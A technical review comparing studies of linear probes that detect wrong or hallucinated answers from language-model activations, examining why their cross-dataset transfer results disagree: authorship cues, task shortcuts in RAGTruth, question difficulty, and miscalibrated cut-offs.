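| Study | Answers | What the probe reads | Largest mixture | Result on unseen datasets |
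|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Supplied | End of the answer | 41 | Clear gain over TruthfulQA alone |
| Cho and colleagues | Supplied | End of the answer | 3 | Clear gain over TruthfulQA alone in the five larger models |
| Azizian and colleagues | Own | End of the answer | 6 | Well below a probe trained on the target |
| Stacey and colleagues | Own | Whole answer | Up to 9 | Gain on short answers, none on long ones |
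| Yang and colleagues | Own | Question | 2 | Mixed |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Own | Question | 1 | No mixture tested |

Whether a study used the model's own answers or supplied statements can't explain the whole disagreement. Stacey and colleagues used the model's own answers and still found a gain from mixing, while Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used supplied statements and found poor transfer. The studies also used different baselines. Liu and colleagues and Cho and colleagues compared their mixtures with a weak single source, while Azizian and colleagues compared theirs with a probe trained on the target. The 41-dataset mixture also fell short of a probe trained on the target, by nearly 10 percentage points for logistic regression.

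A probe can score well without detecting whether an answer is correct. If it is trained on the model's own answers, it can recognise hard questions, which the model is more likely to get wrong. Question difficulty is less useful with supplied answers, because these usually pair a right and a wrong answer to the same question, but the probe can still learn how the wrong answers were written.

### Marks of who wrote the answer

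GPT-4-turbo (GPT-3.5-turbo for one dataset) wrote many of the wrong answers in Liu and colleagues' mixture. A probe could label these correctly just by recognising GPT-written text. This cue would not help it judge a model's own answers, because the same model writes both the right and the wrong ones.

Such marks could make a mixture look better than it is. The large mixture and several of the targets contained falsehoods written by GPT-4, so part of the gain could come from learning GPT-4's style. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA can't learn that style, because the dataset is older than GPT-4. Marks can also make a mixture look worse if those that go with false answers in training go with true answers in the target, or the reverse, as may have happened between TruthfulQA and HaluEval. A probe trained on the target can also use marks found only in that dataset, which widens its lead over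 the mixture.

The wrong answers for the three sentence-completion targets came from the datasets' own lists of options, so these targets partly test whether GPT-4's style explains the gain. The mixture raised logistic regression's accuracy on them by 12.8 points on average, compared with 14.8 points across all eight targets. GPT-4's style therefore can't account for most of the gain on these three, although other signs of where an answer came from might.

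Liu and colleagues also applied their probes, without retraining, to a copy of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to judge answers. Accuracy on unseen task families rose from 69.24% to 75.16% for logistic regression and from 70.47% to 74.46% for the mean-difference probe. They suggest that fine-tuning made the model's hidden states reflect more clearly what is true. But they fine-tuned it on the same supplied answers, which would also have strengthened any traces of where those answers came from.

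Cho and colleagues ruled out the simplest surface cues, such as answer length, for TruthfulQA. They also added the probe direction to the activations of Qwen2 7B, which changed its hallucination rate by 9.1 percentage points. A direction that encoded only who wrote a text would be unlikely to have this effect. However, when they checked for memorisation by having a model generate 200 answers, none matched the reference exactly and only 13 matched in part. The supplied answers are evidently worded differently from a model's own, so it is uncertain how well these probes would work on a model's own phrasing.

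Supplied answers may contain such marks, which makes them weaker evidence for how much mixing datasets helps. They are also weaker evidence that ten examples per dataset are enough, since a probe may need fewer examples to learn a crude difference in style than a subtle sign of error.

### From invented falsehoods to a model's own mistakes

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, tested whether results from supplied statements hold for a model's own answers. They started with Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, which cover six topics. Most of the false statements swap in a random value, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34", and many are absurd. A small neural network trained on five of the topics had worked well on the sixth, and Servedio and colleagues reproduced that result.

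They then made the falsehoods more plausible using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model. For each fact, they measured the sentence's perplexity with every alternative value. They dropped facts whose true version wasn't in the lowest-perplexity tenth, assuming the model hadn't learned them. For each remaining fact, they drew a false version from those with perplexity at most slightly higher than the true version's. For the symbol of tantalum, this changed the false answer from "Cs" to "Tm".

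Finally, they had each model answer each TriviaQA question ten times in full sentences, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini graded the answers. They kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. For example, Llama 2 7B wrote both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Sir Lancelot was married to Queen Guinevere". The questions came from 14 quiz websites, and they trained each probe on questions from 13 of the sites and tested it on questions from the remaining one.

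The table gives average accuracy at the best layer, with the tested topic or website left out of training. Guessing would give about 0.50.

| Statements | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied, mostly random falsehoods | 0.828 | 0.711 |
| Supplied, plausible falsehoods | 0.769 | 0.640 |
| Own answers to TriviaQA | 0.594 | 0.583 |

Adjusting the cut-off didn't improve the last row, and results were similar for the model's own answers to SQuAD and TruthfulQA questions. Thirteen training datasets were therefore not enough here, even though they and the target were all trivia datasets.

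These scores are probably lower than a probe would achieve in ordinary use. Keeping only the questions that a model gets right half the time prevents the probe from using difficulty, since each question has about as many right answers as wrong ones. But it also selects the questions that the model answers inconsistently, where its activations may contain the least information about the truth. Both models are also old. Still, the drop from 0.83 to 0.59 is a reason not to expect probes to match Liu and colleagues' accuracies or Cho and colleagues' AUROCs on a model's own answers.

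### When the task gives the answer away

Datasets of models' own answers can contain shortcuts too. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* examines RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people marked the hallucinations. RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from a structured JSON record. Models hallucinate far more often on the last task, so a probe could use the task as a shortcut.

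The team built a "detector" that flags every business description and nothing else. The reported precision and recall for Llama 2 7B imply a test set of 150 texts per task, with hallucinations in 123 descriptions, 52 answers and 51 summaries. The rule therefore flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated texts (54%) and 27 of the 224 faithful ones (12%). For a yes-or-no rule, with ties counted as half, the AUROC is

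0.5 + (0.544 − 0.121)/2 = 0.712

The table compares this rule with three real detectors. ReDeEP combines measures of attention with measures of how much each layer's feed-forward parts change the output. SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network.

| Detector | All tasks pooled | Questions | Descriptions | Summaries | Moved to SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every description | 0.712 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | – |
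| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.552 |
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.514 |

Much of the pooled performance came from recognising the task, and a linear probe on the last layer identified the JSON prompts perfectly. Within a single task, logistic regression still did better than chance, so the activations contained some information about hallucination. Almost none of it transferred to SQuAD, where the models again answer questions from a passage.

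However, the transfer scores may be too low. The team chose each detector's layer and settings by its pooled score, which a detector can raise by recognising the task. With these choices, logistic regression scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even when trained and tested on the same task, so its scores had little room to fall when it was tested on a different one.

This kind of shortcut arises when pooled datasets have unequal error rates, as they usually do when the training mixture consists of the model's own answers. Suppose a model gets 90% of dataset A right and 10% of an equally large dataset B. A probe that detects only which dataset a question came from has a pooled AUROC of 0.9, but it can't separate right from wrong answers within a third dataset. Azizian and colleagues pooled datasets that included GSM8K and SimpleQA, on which a model's success rates can be far apart. They scored each held-out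 dataset separately, so the shortcut can't have inflated their results. It may have lowered them, if the probes learned to tell the training datasets apart. That possibility makes their pessimistic result weaker evidence that the model has no common direction for correctness.

Adding more datasets can weaken the shortcut. Suppose the mixture gains a dataset in A's format that the model gets 10% right, and another in B's format that it gets 90% right. Format then no longer predicts correctness, so using it doesn't help logistic regression fit the data. On a new dataset with questions in both formats, the new probe will rank answers better than the first one did, because format no longer distorts its scores. But it may be no better at detecting the model's own signs of error.

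A gain from variety therefore doesn't show that a probe has learned a more general signal of correctness. A fairer comparison would remove the shortcut from the smaller training set, for example by balancing right and wrong answers within each task. If the larger mixture still did better, dilution of the shortcut couldn't be the reason. Stacey and colleagues held the number of examples constant but did not separate this dilution from the learning of a more general signal. Their results also depend on the grader, since changing it altered how well the probes seemed to transfer.

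### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

If a probe relies on information private to the model, such as whether it recalled a fact, another model's activations should predict that model's correctness less accurately. *Masked by Consensus* tests this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and, in an appendix, Qwen3 32B. For each model, the team trained probes to predict whether its answer would be right, using either its own activations or another model's. All the probes used activations from the last token of the question, before any answer.

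On the full test sets, the other models' activations did about as well. The paper points out that this could be misleading, because any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. Signs of success in another model's activations would then predict the target model's success as well. The team therefore scored the same probes again, using only questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

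The table shows the AUROC of the model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, each at its best layer. HotpotQA contains factual questions that combine several facts, and GSM1K contains school-level word problems.

| Model being predicted | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, models disagree | HotpotQA, models disagree | MATH, models disagree | GSM1K, models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
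| Gemma 2 9B | +0.031 | +0.081 | +0.035 | +0.005 | −0.145 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 | +0.030 | +0.042 | −0.007 | −0.090 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.005 | +0.039 | +0.031 | +0.011 | −0.096 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.001 | +0.012 | +0.045 | +0.001 | +0.015 |

A model's own activations had an advantage on factual questions but no consistent one in maths. The differences on GSM1K, a maths dataset, are imprecise because each pair of the three smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions. On factual questions, the advantage was absent in early layers and grew with depth, which is consistent with it coming from the model's attempt to recall the fact.

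The advantage is small in absolute terms. The paper's figures imply that on TriviaQA the three smaller models' own probes scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on all questions, but only 0.53 to 0.59 where the models disagreed. These questions are harder for any probe to predict. They are especially hard for the other model's probe, because one model succeeds where the other fails, so any sign of the other model's success leads to the wrong prediction. Even so, most of what these probes detect seems to be available to any model that reads the question. When the team reduced the questions to their names and nouns, probes kept much of their performance on factual questions and MATH, so familiarity with the subject may be a large part of the signal.

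A detector of difficult questions is still useful, but there is less reason to expect it to transfer, because a trivia question can be hard due to an obscure name, while a word problem can be hard because it takes many steps. This is another possible explanation for why the trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues failed on GSM8K. They may have learned what makes trivia difficult, in which case their failure is little evidence on whether factual and arithmetic correctness have separate directions. The same doubt applies to the probes of Yang and colleagues, which also read only the question.

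The concern about difficulty applies less clearly to Azizian and colleagues, because activations at the end of an answer also contain information about the answer. But probes can still use difficulty there, and different kinds of difficulty would produce different probe directions. Cho and colleagues rule this out by using paired answers. Probes on the model's own answers, unlike those on supplied answers, can rely on difficulty, which varies between domains. This may be the main way the type of answer contributes to the conflicting results.

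### Ranking and cut-offs

Servedio and colleagues reproduced a test in which Azaria and Mitchell's network trained on supplied statements and then scored 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written. The last-layer probe ranked the sentences well, with an AUROC of 0.772, but the usual cut-off of 0.5 was badly placed and gave an accuracy of only 0.641. Accuracy rose to 0.726 when the cut-off, now averaging 0.89, was chosen using some of the new sentences. The probe had evidently given most of the model's sentences high scores, perhaps because even the false ones were more plausible than the falsehoods it had trained on. A new cut-off didn't help on the TriviaQA answers, so the ranking itself must have been poor.

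A cut-off can fail to transfer partly because error rates differ between domains. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. These detectors use the models' outputs, for example by comparing five sampled answers, but probes have the same problem. The models' error rates were 2.5% on commonsense questions, 74% on open-domain questions and 93% on TruthfulQA. Cherif chose each cut-off to maximise the F1 score in one domain, then applied it to the others. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged answers that are wrong and the share of wrong answers that are flagged.

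| Cut-off chosen on | Commonsense | Open-domain | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open-domain | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None (flag every answer) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The last row isn't in the paper but follows from the error rate p, because flagging every answer gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). Between the two domains with high error rates, flagging every answer would have scored higher than the transferred cut-offs, even though those cut-offs seem to transfer well. Cherif also concludes that the pattern comes from error rates rather than the detection methods. The commonsense column is based on only five wrong answers.

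If error rates were the only difference between domains, the correction would be simple. Logistic regression estimates the log-odds that an answer is right, so it would be enough to add a constant to every score:

ln(π_target / (1 − π_target)) − ln(π_source / (1 − π_source))

where π is the share of right answers. Going from the open-domain questions (26% right) to the commonsense ones (97.5% right), the constant is 4.71. An answer with an estimated 10% chance of being right would then have a 92.5% chance. The ranking, and so the AUROC, would stay the same, and a small graded sample from the target would be enough to estimate π_target.

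The conformal prediction experiment by Azizian and colleagues shows that the scores of wrong answers can shift on new datasets, as well as the error rate. Standard conformal prediction had limited the share of wrong answers that were accepted to 30% on the source datasets, but in a fifth of the tests on new datasets, that share was 47% or more. A change in the error rate can't explain the increase, because the share is calculated only over wrong answers.

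The probes still had some ability to rank answers. On average, they accepted a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, with the plain cut-off and with both conformal ones, whereas random scores would have led them to accept equal shares. The conformal version for several tasks accepted the fewest wrong answers, but it may be less dependable than it looks. To match an earlier paper's set-up, the team split its source datasets at random into "tasks" of 1,000 examples. Several of these tasks could come from the same dataset and so differ from one another much less than they would from a new domain.
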